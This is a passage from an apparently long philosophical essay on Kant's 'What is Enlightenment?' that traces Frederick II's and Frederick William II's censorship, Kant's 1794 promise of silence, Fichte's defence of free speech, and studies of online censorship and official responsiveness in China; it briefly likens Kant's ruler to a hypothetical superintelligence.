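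Hamann thought the remedy was religious. He wrote that true enlightenment consists in a dependent person's departure from "an exceedingly self-incurred guardianship", and that the fear of the Lord is the beginning of wisdom. First Things treats this as the heart of the letter, which is right as a description of Hamann's purpose. But his diagnosis doesn't depend on his faith, and a reader who doesn't share it can still think that cowardice is the wrong word for being careful around a king with 190,000 soldiers.

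### Whether Kant was acting as a guardian himself

Hamann also accused Kant of placing himself among the guardians. Freyenhagen (2026), in *Enlightening*, develops this into an argument about Kant's position as a writer. Kant says that only a few people have freed themselves from minority by their own efforts, and that these few will spread the spirit of independent thought among the great masses. He never claims to be one of them, but his essay would make little sense if he weren't, because nobody would take instruction in thinking for oneself from an author who had not managed it. So the essay divides people into a few who are enlightened and many who are waiting to be, and Kant writes as one of the few, addressing the many. Freyenhagen calls this an implicit epistemic authoritarianism, meaning that Kant assumes authority over what others should think.

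Freyenhagen thinks this difficulty would remain even if Kant had left out his advice to obey Frederick. On his argument, it also doesn't matter that Kant tells readers only to think for themselves and not what to conclude. Freyenhagen compares Kant unfavourably with Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno. He reads their *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, written during the Second World War, as an attempt to cure themselves of their own illusions, with any benefit to readers a side effect. He also questions how the enlightened few could help anyone. If they direct other people's thinking, those people are still in minority, but if they don't, it is unclear what their help consists of.

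The best reply for Kant is that an example can help people without directing them. Someone who watches a man walk learns that walking is possible, but must still move his own legs. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* argues that Kant's essays practice the public use of reason as well as recommending it. Kant gives his readers reasons they can examine, under his own name, in a journal that published other people's answers to the same question. A doctor who prescribes a diet saves his patient the trouble of thinking, but Kant's readers must think through his argument and are free to decide that he is wrong, as Hamann did within the month.

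This reply seems to answer the main charge, authoritarianism. An author can believe that he sees something his readers have missed without asking them to take his word for it, and if that were authoritarian, it would be hard to write an honest essay. The reply is less effective as a defense of Kant's tone. His contempt for the unthinking masses and his remark about "the entire fair sex" suggest that he did not expect to learn much from most of the people he wanted to enlighten.

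### Frederick's own record

Frederick eased censorship when he took the throne but later restored it. In June 1740, within days of becoming king, he allowed a Berlin newspaper to print local news uncensored, remarking that newspapers had to be left alone if they were to be interesting. He went to war over Silesia that December, and by 1743 censors were again reading the papers. An edict of 1749 set up a general system of censorship, and another of 1772 renewed it.

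The king could also be touchy. In 1752 Voltaire, then living at his court, published a satire on the president of the Berlin Academy, and Frederick had the executioner burn it in public. *The Philosopher King*, an episode of a podcast on the history of free speech by the American organisation FIRE, describes Frederick's rule as erratic, with absolutism often prevailing over his enlightened ideals, and says he favoured enlightenment for the elite but not for the masses.

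Lessing's complaint of August 1769 was about politics. He asked Nicolai to imagine a writer in Berlin who spoke up for the rights of subjects, or against exploitation and despotism. Nicolai would soon discover, he said, which country was "the most enslaved land in Europe". Lessing was angry, and his claim is hard to believe, since Russia was enserfing its peasants at the time. But his test was fair, because it concerned the sort of criticism a king would least want to hear.

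Fourteen years later the members of the Wednesday Society still could not agree how free they were. Möhsen's claim of forty years of freedom did not convince Nicolai, one of the country's leading publishers, who had to get books past the censor. Nicolai said the press was so oppressed that people should fear the smallest restriction more than the greatest extension of its freedom. Mendelssohn recognised that if the Society ever published its debates, it would have to leave out their most important question, which was how much the public could be told.

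The strongest evidence against Kant's picture is a rescript, a written order from the king. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas quotes it in *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962) and dates it to 1784. It forbade private persons to publicly judge, especially unfavourably, the actions, laws and orders of sovereigns, their officials and their courts, or to print reports they received about such matters. The king's reason was that a private person cannot judge these things because he does not know all the circumstances and motives.

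If the date is right, Frederick's government issued the rescript in the same year that Kant praised him for letting subjects criticise his laws. Habermas gives no month, so it is unclear whether the rescript came before or after Kant wrote. The two texts use "private" in opposite ways. In the rescript, a private person is someone without an office, the same person Kant encourages to speak in public as a scholar.

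The rescript may have been narrower in practice than its wording. Its reference to sovereigns and courts in the plural suggests that the government was worried partly about newspapers offending foreign rulers, and Klein's article defending modest criticism came out in Berlin the same year. Frederick's officials were also inviting criticism of the draft law code. So Prussians could criticise some laws when the government had asked for their views, which is far less than being free to argue about whatever they liked. Kant's description is much more accurate for religion. The argument from superior knowledge was doubtful in Frederick's case but would be far stronger for a superintelligence.

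### The nephew

Frederick William II became king in August 1786. He inherited his uncle's army and the powers that went with it, but not his uncle's indifference to religious opinions, on which Kant's bargain had depended as much as on the soldiers. (A ruler without successors would at least spare its subjects this danger.) On 3 July 1788 Frederick William replaced Zedlitz as head of the Spiritual Department with Johann Christoph Wöllner, a former pastor and a fellow member of the Rosicrucians, a mystical secret order. Zedlitz, whose rulings had protected clergymen's books, no longer had any say in the matter.

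Wöllner issued the Edict on Religion six days later. Much like Kant's rule for pastors, it let clergymen who privately disbelieved their church's doctrines keep their posts if they taught those doctrines faithfully. But it promised the king's subjects freedom of conscience only if each kept his particular opinions to himself and took care not to spread them. That condition would abolish the public use of reason in religion. If Kant's argument of 1786 was right, it also took back most of the freedom of thought that the edict offered.

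A censorship edict followed on 19 December 1788. Its stated aim was to suppress writings against the general principles of religion, the state, or moral and civil order, without hindering decent, serious and modest inquiry into truth. Under that wording, a censor could have approved nearly everything or very little, depending on how strict he was. In 1791 Wöllner set up a commission to examine the beliefs of clergymen and teachers, and its members gained a say in the censorship of religious books.

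Spalding, Teller and Diterich, members of the Wednesday Society who sat on the church's governing board in Berlin, joined a protest against the Edict on Religion, and Spalding gave up preaching. Johann Heinrich Schulz, the clergyman whose book Zedlitz had protected in 1783, went on denying the Trinity in his village church, and the authorities prosecuted him. The judges were willing to let him remain a preacher, though not a Lutheran one. The king dismissed him anyway and punished the judges who had sided with him, much as Frederick had punished judges in 1779. Kant's distinction would not have saved Schulz's post, because his offence was what he taught his parish.

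In 1792 Kant sent the *Berlinische Monatsschrift* a series of essays on religion. The censor passed the first, on the evil in human nature, but refused the second because it dealt with biblical theology. Biester appealed to the king without success. Kant then turned the essays into a book and asked the theologians at Königsberg whether it fell within their field. They said it did not, so he got permission to print from the philosophy faculty at Jena, outside Prussia, and *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* came out in 1793. According to Schmidt, the journal moved from Berlin to Jena after 1792 to escape the tighter censorship, and it closed in 1796.

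### The order of 1794

On 1 October 1794 Wöllner wrote in the king's name to Kant, who was seventy and the most famous philosopher in Germany. He accused Kant of misusing his philosophy to distort and disparage basic teachings of the Bible and Christianity, in the *Religion* and in shorter works. He said Kant had acted irresponsibly against his duty as a teacher of the young and against the king's fatherly intentions for the country. He demanded that Kant account for himself at once and use his talents to further those intentions, and threatened him with unpleasant measures if he persisted.

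Kant's 1784 distinction allowed the king to complain that Kant had violated his duty as a teacher, and to demand that he serve the king's intentions in his teaching. A professor in the lecture room was filling a post, much like a pastor teaching catechism, and the government that employed him could tell him what not to teach. If Wöllner had ordered Kant to keep his views on Christianity out of his lectures, Kant could have objected in print but would have had to obey.

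The complaint about his book was different, because Kant had published the *Religion* as a scholar, under his own name, for anyone to read. No version of the distinction lets a ruler punish an author for that. Wöllner treated the two complaints as one, as though a professor were on duty whenever he wrote.

Kant separated them again in his reply of 12 October. He said that as a teacher of the young he had never judged the Bible or Christianity in his lectures. He denied that the book could harm the public, because ordinary people would find it unintelligible and it was really a debate among scholars. Klein and Svarez had given the same reason for sparing learned treatises while censoring popular books. This defence, made under the king's displeasure, is surprising from Kant, whose scholar of 1784 wrote for the entire reading public.

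Kant ended his letter to the king by promising, "as Your Majesty's most loyal subject", to refrain completely from public statements on religion, natural or revealed, in lectures and in writings, so as to remove all suspicion. His own principles required him to give up the lectures if the king insisted, but gave the king no claim to his writings. In a private note from the time, he reasoned that recanting would be base but that silence in a case like this was a subject's duty, and that although everything a person says must be true, he need not say every truth in public.

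This was the kind of obedience the bargain demands, and it exposes a gap in the bargain. A subject who disagrees with a command may criticise it in print afterwards, but he cannot do so if the command is to stop publishing, and Kant's essay suggests no other remedy. Kant had called censorship beneath a monarch's dignity, but Frederick William disagreed, and he controlled the army.

The king died in November 1797, and in the autumn of 1798 Kant published both letters in the preface to *The Conflict of the Faculties*. He explained in a footnote that he had carefully chosen to make the promise as His Majesty's subject, so that he gave up his freedom only for that king's lifetime. Some readers have thought this too clever for a man who condemned all lying, since Wöllner surely took the promise to be permanent. But a temporary promise is consistent with the 1784 essay, where Kant says that a person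 may postpone his own enlightenment for a time but may never renounce it.

The book also revised Kant's position on professors. In 1784 he had placed every appointed teacher under the orders of whoever appointed him. After receiving such orders himself, he wanted an exception for philosophers. The book argued that a government may decide what the faculties of theology, law and medicine teach, because they train the pastors, judges and doctors through whom it influences the people, but that the philosophy faculty must be free to examine everything they teach.

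He could publish all this because the new king, Frederick William III, had dismissed Wöllner that spring and let the policy lapse. But the king did not leave private discussion entirely free. Kant had written in 1793 that secret societies would disappear if governments encouraged people's freedom to communicate about matters that concern everyone. On 20 October 1798 the king issued an edict against secret societies that might endanger public security. *Authority, Publicity, and the Spirit of Freedom* records that the Wednesday Society dissolved itself.

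## How free discussion was meant to lead to self-government

In the last sentence of his 1784 essay, Kant predicts that free thinking will eventually change the government that allows it, so that free discussion will not always depend on who is king. He describes "the propensity and calling to think freely" as a seed that nature cares for most tenderly. Once nature has unwrapped the seed from its "hard shell", free thinking "gradually works back upon the mentality of the people", who become "capable of freedom in acting". Eventually it also affects "the principles of government", and the government finds it profitable to treat the human being "in keeping with his dignity".

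Kant's "hard shell" is the obedience that Frederick's subjects owed him. Kant describes each step from that obedience to a better government in about a clause. His other writings of the period explain some of the reasoning and contradict it in one place.

### From the seed to the state

The freedom to think can't change anything until people use it. Kant relied on the few who already think for themselves to spread the habit, which assumes that other people can follow them. Foster points out that Kant's free discussion takes place in writing, which probably requires more than basic literacy. Foster adds that Frederick's school regulation of 1763 arguably did more for social discipline than for free thinking. Kant also compares free thinking to a seed inside a hard shell. The shell protects the seed for a while, but kills it if it never opens. Kant leaves the opening to nature and doesn't say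 what the king or the people would have to do to bring it about.

Next, thinking has to change people's mentality (*Sinnesart*), their settled way of seeing things. Kant assumes that a man who has learned to question a creed will carry the habit into the rest of his life, including the parts in which he must obey. Hamann's complaint about wearing a slave's smock at home suggests that daily obedience could instead shape his mentality more than occasional free reading does, and Kant does not rule this out in his essay.

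By 1798 Kant thought he had some evidence of a change in mentality. In *The Contest of Faculties* (also translated as *The Conflict of the Faculties*), he pointed to people outside France who had openly sympathised with the revolutionaries but had no intention of joining them. He took their sympathy as a sign of humanity's moral character. It does suggest that ideas about rights had reached a wide public, but because these people were only spectators, it is weak evidence that they could have governed themselves.

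The weakest step is from thinking freely to acting freely, which Kant does not argue for. His comparison with the walking cart counts against it, since it implies that a people would learn to govern itself by governing. Kant drew this conclusion himself in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he was uneasy with clever men who said that a people working towards civil freedom, or a landowner's serfs, were not yet ripe for freedom. He wrote that on this view freedom would never come, because nobody can ripen for it without first being free. He accepted that the first attempts would be crude, and often more dangerous than living under someone else's orders and care, but he thought people learn only from their own attempts.

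This is hard to reconcile with the 1784 essay, in which people seem to become fit for civil freedom before they have much of it. The best explanation is that the bargain left subjects some room to act. Kant describes congregations that agree, after public discussion, to reorganise their church, and he wants the crown to protect them. Their members would be running something together, if only on a small scale. People would lose even this practice under a ruler who left them nothing to run.

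The last step depends on the ruler's self-interest. Kant says the government will find the change profitable but doesn't explain why. He had given a reason a month earlier in the same journal, in *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim*. There he argued that a ruler who restricts civil freedom damages trade, which weakens his state against rival neighbours. Rulers therefore relax their restrictions, and enlightenment gradually spreads upwards until it influences how they govern.

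In 1793 Kant added the cost of war as a second pressure. In the third part of his essay *On the Common Saying*, usually called *Theory and Practice*, he argues that armies and war debts will keep growing until "impotence must eventually bring about what good will ought to have done". The people, who pay for wars, will then have the decisive voice on whether to fight them. Kant admitted that human beings do not usually give up power by choice, and he called his account "only an opinion and a mere hypothesis".

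Both pressures work only on a ruler who needs his subjects. An eighteenth-century king benefited from an educated and enterprising people because he taxed them and recruited soldiers from them. The process could stop here if a ruler's strength no longer depended on what his subjects could do, or if he could get the benefits of free thought without giving up any power.

Prussia's later history partly fits Kant's theory. Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, and within about two years the king's ministers had abolished hereditary serfdom and given the towns elected councils. Theodor von Schön, who helped draft the edict on serfdom, had studied at Königsberg under Kant and under Kraus, who received Hamann's letter. So free discussion had supplied some of the ideas, but it took a defeat to make the king adopt them. In 1815 he promised his people a representative body, but he never properly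 delivered it, and from 1819 his government tightened press censorship. Prussia got a constitution only after the revolution of 1848.

It is also unclear whether Kant's last sentence describes self-government at all, because an absolute king can treat people in keeping with their dignity. In 1798 Kant said that monarchs who still rule autocratically have a duty to govern in a republican spirit, by the laws that a mature people would give itself, even if they do not ask the people for consent. He saw this as a stage on the way to a republican constitution, under which citizens consent to the laws through representatives. He had demanded in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) that every state have such a constitution.

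Even then, Kant would not have let everyone vote. In 1793 he argued that only men who were their own masters and lived by selling what was theirs should have the vote. A wigmaker qualified because he sold wigs, but a barber did not because he sold only his labour. Kant admitted that the qualification was "somewhat difficult" to define.

### What no ruler may decide

Kant limits what the ruler may decide during this slow process. "The touchstone of whatever can be decided upon as law for a people", he writes, is "whether a people could impose such a law upon itself". He reasons that a monarch's authority to make laws rests on his uniting the people's collective will in his own, so he has even less right than the people to decide what they may never decide for themselves.

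Kant worked out this test more fully in 1793, when he derived it from an original contract, the agreement by which a people would form a state. He says that nobody ever made such a contract and nobody needs to have. It is an idea of reason that obliges every legislator to make only laws that could have come from the united will of a whole people. A law giving one class of subjects a hereditary right to rule the others would fail the test, because a whole people could not possibly agree to it. A war tax that fell proportionately on everyone would pass even if the taxpayers thought the war unnecessary, because the war might be unavoidable. A tax on some landowners that exempted others of the same rank would fail, and the people could protest against it.

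A law passes the test if a people could agree to it, which is a much weaker requirement than a vote. Kant thinks everyone then has a duty to regard the law as just, even if the people would refuse it when asked. The test rules out laws that set some subjects above others for no good reason, but it leaves a ruler free to choose among most other laws. The ruler also applies the test himself. Subjects who think a law fails it may say so, but they still have to obey.

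Kant's other limit concerns how long a creed may be fixed. He imagines a synod of clergymen who want to swear an oath to an unalterable creed, so as to exercise "an unceasing guardianship" over their members and through them over the people. He says that such a contract is void even if the supreme power ratifies it, because it would be "a crime against human nature" for one age to prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors. A people might accept a fixed religious order for a short time while expecting a better one, but it may not agree, "even for a single lifetime", to a religious constitution that nobody may doubt in public.

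Kant also explains how such a temporary order would end. Citizens publish remarks on its defects until many of them, though not necessarily all, understand the problem well enough to make a joint proposal to the crown. The crown then protects the congregations that want to change, without hindering those that prefer the old arrangement. This is the 1784 essay's fullest description of how published discussion can influence government, and it lets the people persuade one another and make a request that only the crown can grant.

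If these limits apply only to religion and not to political power, a ruler could let people question every creed and still keep control of everything else forever.

The essay's examples of permanent arrangements are all religious, which supports the narrow reading. Kant says he has placed the main point of enlightenment "chiefly in matters of religion", and he forbids "a permanent religious constitution not to be doubted publicly by anyone". When he repeated the rule in 1793, he again illustrated it with a church constitution. He never says that a people may not accept a permanent royal house, a claim that would have drawn the attention of Prussia's own.

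The wording of the test supports the wider reading, because it covers whatever might become law for a people. Kant says that later generations must be able to enlarge their knowledge "especially in such urgent matters" as religion, which implies that they must be able to do so in other matters too. He emphasizes religion, he says, because minority there is the most harmful kind and because rulers have no interest in playing guardian over the arts and sciences. Neither reason excludes politics, and he goes straight on to praise a king who allows criticism of his laws. His examples in 1793 include taxes and hereditary rank. He also rules out permanent self-binding outside religion there, saying that nobody can sign away all his rights and keep only duties, because he would lose the right to make contracts and so cancel the one he had just made.

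The test, then, seems to cover every law. The ban on permanence is harder to extend. Its purpose is to let later generations find and correct mistakes, which a creed that nobody may doubt prevents by definition. A permanent ruler who lets people doubt him does not obviously prevent this, because they can go on learning, though they cannot act on what they learn.

Whether such a ruler breaks the rule depends on whether Kant meant progress in understanding alone or in institutions as well. He writes mainly about knowledge and its errors, which suggests understanding alone. But he also discusses sending proposals to the crown and ends with hopes for government, and both would have little point unless he wanted institutions to improve too.

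### Freedom of the pen

Kant's fullest defence of free publication came out of his trouble with the Berlin censors. After they refused his manuscript on religion in 1792, he asked Biester to return it and offered a strictly moral essay instead. That essay became the first part of *On the Common Saying*, according to the introduction, and Kant added a second part on politics, directed against Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes had argued that a head of state can do his subjects no wrong. Kant agreed that subjects may not use force against the head of state, but he found the general claim "appalling".

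Kant argues that a subject who does not resist his ruler must be able to assume that the ruler does not want to wrong him. The subject still has rights that he cannot give up even if he wants to, and he may judge for himself whether someone has violated them. If he thinks a law wrongs him, he must attribute this to the ruler's error or ignorance of the law's consequences. A well-meaning ruler would want to know about the wrong, so he should approve of the subject's pointing it out in print. To suppose that a head of state never errs, Kant says, is to represent him "as favored with divine inspiration and raised above humanity".

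Kant calls this freedom of the pen "the sole palladium of the people's rights", after the statue that was supposed to keep Troy safe. A ruler who takes it away leaves his people with no claim to any right against him. He also keeps himself from learning about things he would change if he knew of them.

The argument assumes that the ruler can make mistakes, and Kant says different things about which kinds. Earlier in the same part, he says that a legislator can misjudge whether a law is prudent but not whether it is just, because the original contract gives him an infallible standard. If so, critics are useful mainly for telling him facts, such as that a tax he thought equal falls much harder on one province than another. A ruler who already knew all the facts would have little use for critics.

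Kant also has an argument for free discussion that would hold even if the ruler never erred. In matters of universal human duty, he writes, each person "requires to be convinced by reason that this coercion is in conformity with right", since otherwise he falls into contradiction with himself. Subjects would therefore need to see for themselves that the ruler's commands were right, which they could do only if they were free to examine and dispute his reasons. This seems the stronger of the two arguments, though Kant gives it only a sentence.

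In the 1793 text, unlike the 1784 essay, Kant requires writers to keep within the limits of "esteem and love for the constitution" they live under. He expects writers to hold one another to these limits so that they don't lose their freedom, and he does not ask for a censor. But a nervous government could easily decide that a pamphlet showed too little esteem.

In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if its principle could not be made public. If a ruler must hide his intentions because everyone would otherwise oppose his policy, the need for secrecy shows that the policy is unjust. In 1798 Kant asked why no ruler had ever dared to say openly that he recognises no rights of the people against himself, and answered that such a declaration would rouse all his subjects against him.

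Kant saw that the test can show that a policy is unjust but not that it is just, because a ruler with decisively more power than anyone else has no need to hide an unjust policy. Publicity is therefore a poor check on a ruler whom nobody could resist, though it is a useful one on an ordinary king, who has to worry about opposition.

Kant returned to the question of who advises the ruler in the *Second Supplement*, which he added to *Toward Perpetual Peace* in 1796. It contains a mock secret treaty article that requires states armed for war to consult the opinions of philosophers on how peace is possible. Kant says the article is secret because a legislator, to whom we must naturally attribute the utmost wisdom, would find it humiliating to seek instruction from his own subjects. The legislator can avoid this by letting philosophers speak in public, which they will do uninvited.

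Most scholars read the article as ironic, but its proposal is serious and quite modest. Kant asks the state only to give philosophers a hearing, not to prefer their principles to the rulings of its lawyers. He also does not want philosophers to become kings, because he thinks possessing power inevitably corrupts the free judgment of reason.

### Fichte demands it back

In the spring of 1793, a few months before *Theory and Practice* appeared, the young philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte made a much angrier case for the same freedom. Kant had helped start his career. EBSCO's *Fichte Advocates Free Speech* recounts that Kant arranged for his own publisher to print Fichte's first book in 1792, and that many readers took the anonymous work for Kant's. Fichte published the new piece anonymously too, in Danzig. He wrote it as a speech, and its title demands that the princes of Europe return the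 freedom of thought they have suppressed. *The Revelatory Moment*, a study of Fichte and the French Revolution, describes it as an appeal for unconditional freedom of public expression, made when most educated Germans were turning against the Revolution.

Fichte distinguishes rights that a person may trade away from rights that are inalienable. People may give up a right to do what morality merely permits, but not a right to what they need in order to be moral beings at all, such as thinking for themselves. Fichte argues that the right to receive ideas is equally inalienable, because people develop their minds by taking in what others offer them. Since nobody can receive ideas unless others may share them, princes cannot justify stopping people from spreading their thoughts by saying that they leave them free to think. Fichte also tells the prince that he is not God to his people, who look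 to God for happiness and to the prince only to protect their rights.

Demanding something back implies that it was already yours. If people have an inalienable right to think and publish, they cannot owe a king obedience in exchange for it, any more than a man owes a thief something for giving back his purse. Kant himself, in his 1784 essay, called giving up enlightenment a violation of "the sacred right of humanity", which suggests that Frederick was only doing his duty by allowing free discussion. Kant would still have said that subjects must obey, but he would have needed another reason. In 1793 he gave one, arguing that a single authority is needed to settle disputes about rights.

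Fichte had defended the other side not long before. In an unpublished draft, probably from 1792, he urged Prussians to respect the Edict on Religion and the good intentions behind it (Sauter 2008, *Conscience and the Rhetoric of Freedom*). A year later he warned that humanity takes gruesome revenge on its oppressors. Sauter attributes the change partly to the frustration of a talented and quarrelsome young man who depended on patrons, and argues that Fichte looked down on the common people in both texts. This is a good reason not to treat Fichte as a democrat. But his argument about receiving ideas does not depend on his motives, and it covers common readers whether or not he cared much about them.

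### A contract with the king, or caution

Readers disagree about what Kant was offering Frederick. Foucault (1984), in *What is Enlightenment?*, thinks Kant was proposing a deal, "the contract of rational despotism with free reason". On this reading, Kant tells the king that free public reasoning will best guarantee obedience, provided that the political principle his subjects must obey itself conforms to universal reason. If the king's commands don't meet this condition, he has broken the contract.

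Kant never states the condition in this form, but Foucault has good grounds for it. The test of a possible law limits what the ruler may command, and Kant says that the king's authority to legislate rests on his uniting the people's will.

Foucault's reading of the essay as a contract fits poorly with other parts of the text. Kant says that the army guarantees public peace, whereas in Foucault's version free reasoning itself secures obedience. Foucault also reverses the maxim to "Obey, and you will be able to reason as much as you like", which makes free discussion a reward for obedience. Kant puts the permission to argue first. The largest problem is that a contract normally says what happens if one side breaks it, and Kant had no remedy against a king who did, as his own promise of silence in 1794 showed. Kant seems instead to describe a duty of the ruler, which his subjects can point out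 but cannot enforce.

The rival view is that Kant wrote what a cautious critic of absolute monarchy could get past a censor. Laursen argues along these lines in *The Subversive Kant*, reading Kant as turning the official vocabulary of "public" against the absolutist state. Foster notes that Kant is unclear about who can become enlightened and when, and that he hedges on whether government will improve. Foster uses this to support his view that the essay is advice to a prince, but it fits a writer worried about censors at least as well. In 1766 Kant wrote to Mendelssohn that he was firmly convinced of many things he would never have the courage to say, though he would never say anything he did not believe.

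Kant seems to have meant what he said about obedience. He defended it in 1793 at much greater length than any censor would have required, and in 1798, after Wöllner's fall, he still denied that subjects may rebel. Caution probably does explain why he wrote so little in 1784 about how a government might change, and why he left that change to nature.

### Five conditions

Kant's essay and the later texts support five conditions under which an arrangement like Frederick's deserves praise, though he never lists them. A ruler who did not meet every one would be offering less than Kant described.

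1. Discussion is unrestricted. Anyone may publish on any subject, including religion and the ruler's own laws. The limit that Kant added in 1793, esteem for the constitution, weakens this condition, so the 1784 version is the better standard.

2. Obedience goes no further than common purposes need. In 1784 Kant justifies obedience by the needs of the commonwealth's business, and tells the monarch to leave his subjects' salvation to them and only to stop them from forcibly hindering one another. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general principle behind his later political writings, which is that coercion is justifiable only to prevent hindrances to freedom.

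3. Nothing is fixed forever. People may accept an arrangement for a time, but no generation may put it beyond public doubt or prevent the next from correcting it. Whether this also rules out a permanent ruler whom everyone may criticise is the part that Kant left open.

4. Discussion can reach and change government. There has to be some route by which a widely shared conclusion alters what the ruler does, like the proposals to the crown. A king who let his subjects publish everything and read none of it would meet the first condition and fail this one.

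5. The people become able to act freely. This is the result that the other four are for, and Kant sets no date for it. Someone judging a ruler could still ask whether people decide more for themselves than their parents did.

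## What happens when people may criticise but not decide

In 1784 Kant had no example of a country where free discussion had led the people to govern themselves. Since then, many governments have let people complain while keeping the decisions for themselves. None has allowed discussion as free as Kant described, so they test his prediction imperfectly, but they show which criticism rulers tolerate and what makes them act on it.

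Researchers have studied this arrangement most closely in China. The Communist Party allows nobody to compete with it for national power, but people there post a great deal of online criticism of how officials govern.

### What Chinese censors delete

King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011 before censors could remove them, then checked repeatedly to see which had been deleted. They chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular video game, and analysed a random sample of about 127,000 posts. Censors deleted roughly 13% of all posts, mostly by hand and within a day.

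A topic's apparent political sensitivity explained little of this. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the topics that the researchers had rated most sensitive and 16% on the least sensitive. The researchers then identified the event behind each sudden surge in discussion of a topic. They counted an event as collective action if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, concerned people who had organised one before, or stirred the kind of nationalism that had led to protests in the past. Surges about such events raised the share of posts deleted by an average of 27 percentage points, while surges about government policy or other news did not raise it.

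Whether a post praised or attacked the government made no measurable difference to whether Chinese censors deleted it. They deleted about 80% of posts about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and a bombing in Fuzhou, but only about 10% of posts about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. People could criticise almost anyone except the censors. One blogger kept a post describing the city government of Yulin as shameless, greedy and inhumane. Censors removed another that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's treatment of people whose homes it had demolished. They also removed posts about a rush to buy salt, which was rumoured to protect against radiation.

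King and colleagues concluded that the Chinese people were "individually free but collectively in chains". They acknowledged that their method missed posts that people were too frightened to write or that software blocked before publication, and that these were probably the discussions the government cared about most.

The same researchers avoided part of this problem by writing posts themselves. For *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014), King, Pan and Roberts opened accounts on 100 Chinese sites and submitted 1,200 different posts between April and July 2013. An account that supported the government over a protest criticised it over an unrelated policy, or the other way round, and the researchers assigned these combinations at random. Writing about one of four collective-action events raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Writing against the government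 instead of for it had no clear effect. Two-thirds of the sites used software that held back some posts for review, and 63% of those posts never appeared.

The team also built its own Chinese website, closed to the public, and asked the software company's support staff how to censor it. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users.

Censors seemed to treat criticism of the president in much the same way. When Xi Jinping queued for steamed buns at a Beijing restaurant in December 2013, people used the news to write about house prices, corruption and the absence of elections. Censors deleted 18% of posts that criticised him and 14% of posts that supported him, a gap well within the margin of error.

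The Chinese censors tolerated much of the criticism but stepped in when people might act together, which is the point at which Kant's citizens take their joint proposal to the crown. King and colleagues suggest that the leadership can also use angry posts to learn which local officials are corrupt or incompetent, and replace them before people protest. The Chinese case suggests that Kant was right about how much a ruler can learn from freedom of the pen, but that a ruler can learn this without coming any closer to sharing power.

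### Criticism by invitation

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, pointed out that many of the posts in the 2011 sample coincided with campaigns in which the government had asked the public to criticise its proposals. A censor who leaves up criticism that the government requested shows little tolerance. After reanalysing the data and studying censorship directives, they concluded that the original claim should be more conservative. The same doubt applies to Frederick's invitation to comment on the draft law code.

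The 2013 experiment only partly answers this objection. It shows that critics fared no worse than supporters on a given topic. But the researchers had picked policies that people were already discussing widely, so it can't show that every topic was equally open.

Professional journalists seem to have had a stricter limit. *Dilemma of Criticism* (Shao, 2018) reports a survey experiment in which about 60 media professionals tended to tolerate complaints about poor public services but block challenges to the Party's leading role. They were far more likely to censor a text that did both. The sample is small, and people may not behave at work as they say they would in a survey. Still, a ruler could plausibly make this distinction, since someone who complains about a bad road accepts that mending it is the government's job.

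Bei Qin, David Strömberg and Yanhui Wu (2017) cast doubt on the other half of the original finding, that censors remove talk of protest. In *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?* they examined 13.2 billion posts from 2009 to 2013 on Sina Weibo, a service resembling Twitter, and found a great many about strikes and demonstrations. They think the government left these up partly because they were useful for surveillance. The censors' rule was evidently looser than "no collective action", but the posts could still put their writers at risk.

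Most of this evidence is from 2013 or earlier, and conditions have since become harsher. In September 2013 China's highest court and its chief prosecutors announced that someone who posted a defamatory falsehood could go to prison if others reposted it 500 times. Mary Gallagher and Blake Miller argued in *Who, Not What* (2021) that the authorities care less about what people say than who says it, and are harshest with users who have large followings. These users most resemble Kant's scholar, who addresses the entire reading public.

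The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tested the messaging app WeChat and reported in *Censored Contagion* (2020) that the app had blocked 516 combinations of keywords about the coronavirus between 1 January and 15 February. Some criticised the government's handling of the outbreak, but others referred neutrally to its policies, or to Li Wenliang, the Wuhan doctor whom police had reprimanded for warning colleagues about the disease. These blocks seem inconsistent with a rule that spares criticism and removes only calls to action. They also fit Kant's warning that a ruler who silences people keeps himself ignorant.

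The Citizen Lab's method differs too much from the earlier ones for us to calculate from these studies how far censorship has tightened. Official policy can also move away from bans. Tai (2014), in *China's Media Censorship*, studied 1,403 secret directives to the news media and found that over the years the propaganda authorities banned fewer reports and more often told editors how to cover stories.

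Chinese citizens often express little opposition to censorship, which is a problem for Kant's expectation that people would value free discussion more as they practised it. Yang, in *Censoring the Small Stuff*, attributes this to "normalization", in which people come to see censorship as an ordinary part of life because censors remove much more than obvious political threats. If Yang is right, people can get used to censorship as well as to free discussion.

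### When a county government answers

A government can tolerate criticism and still ignore it. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, tested what makes Chinese officials reply. On the web forums of 2,103 county governments, they posted a request from an invented man who wanted help getting Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit. He wrote that he and his wife had lost their jobs, his mother was ill, his son's school fees were due, and the residential committee had told him he did not qualify.

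Some counties received only this request, and 32% of them answered. In other counties the man added that people around him had the same problem, and that if the county could not help, "we'll try to figure out what we can do together". This raised the reply rate by about 10 percentage points. A threat to report the problem to higher officials raised it by about 8 points. When he wrote that he was a long-standing Party member who had always followed its leadership, the rate rose by 4 points, an increase that could have been due to chance.

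The hint of joint action also made officials more likely to reply publicly and to explain in detail how to apply, although most people who had commented on the design thought it too mild to have any effect. The threat to complain to officials' superiors had no clear effect on public replies, perhaps because those facing it wanted to settle the matter quietly.

The experiment measured only replies to one kind of welfare request, so the researchers could not learn whether a real applicant would have received any money. The man also asked for an existing benefit, not a change to the rules. Even so, officials responded to what he might do or whom he might tell, while his loyalty earned him no reliable advantage. His threat to tell their superiors worked only because they had superiors. Frederick II had no higher level of government to which anyone could report him, and neither do China's national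 leaders.

### Consultation as a substitute for elections

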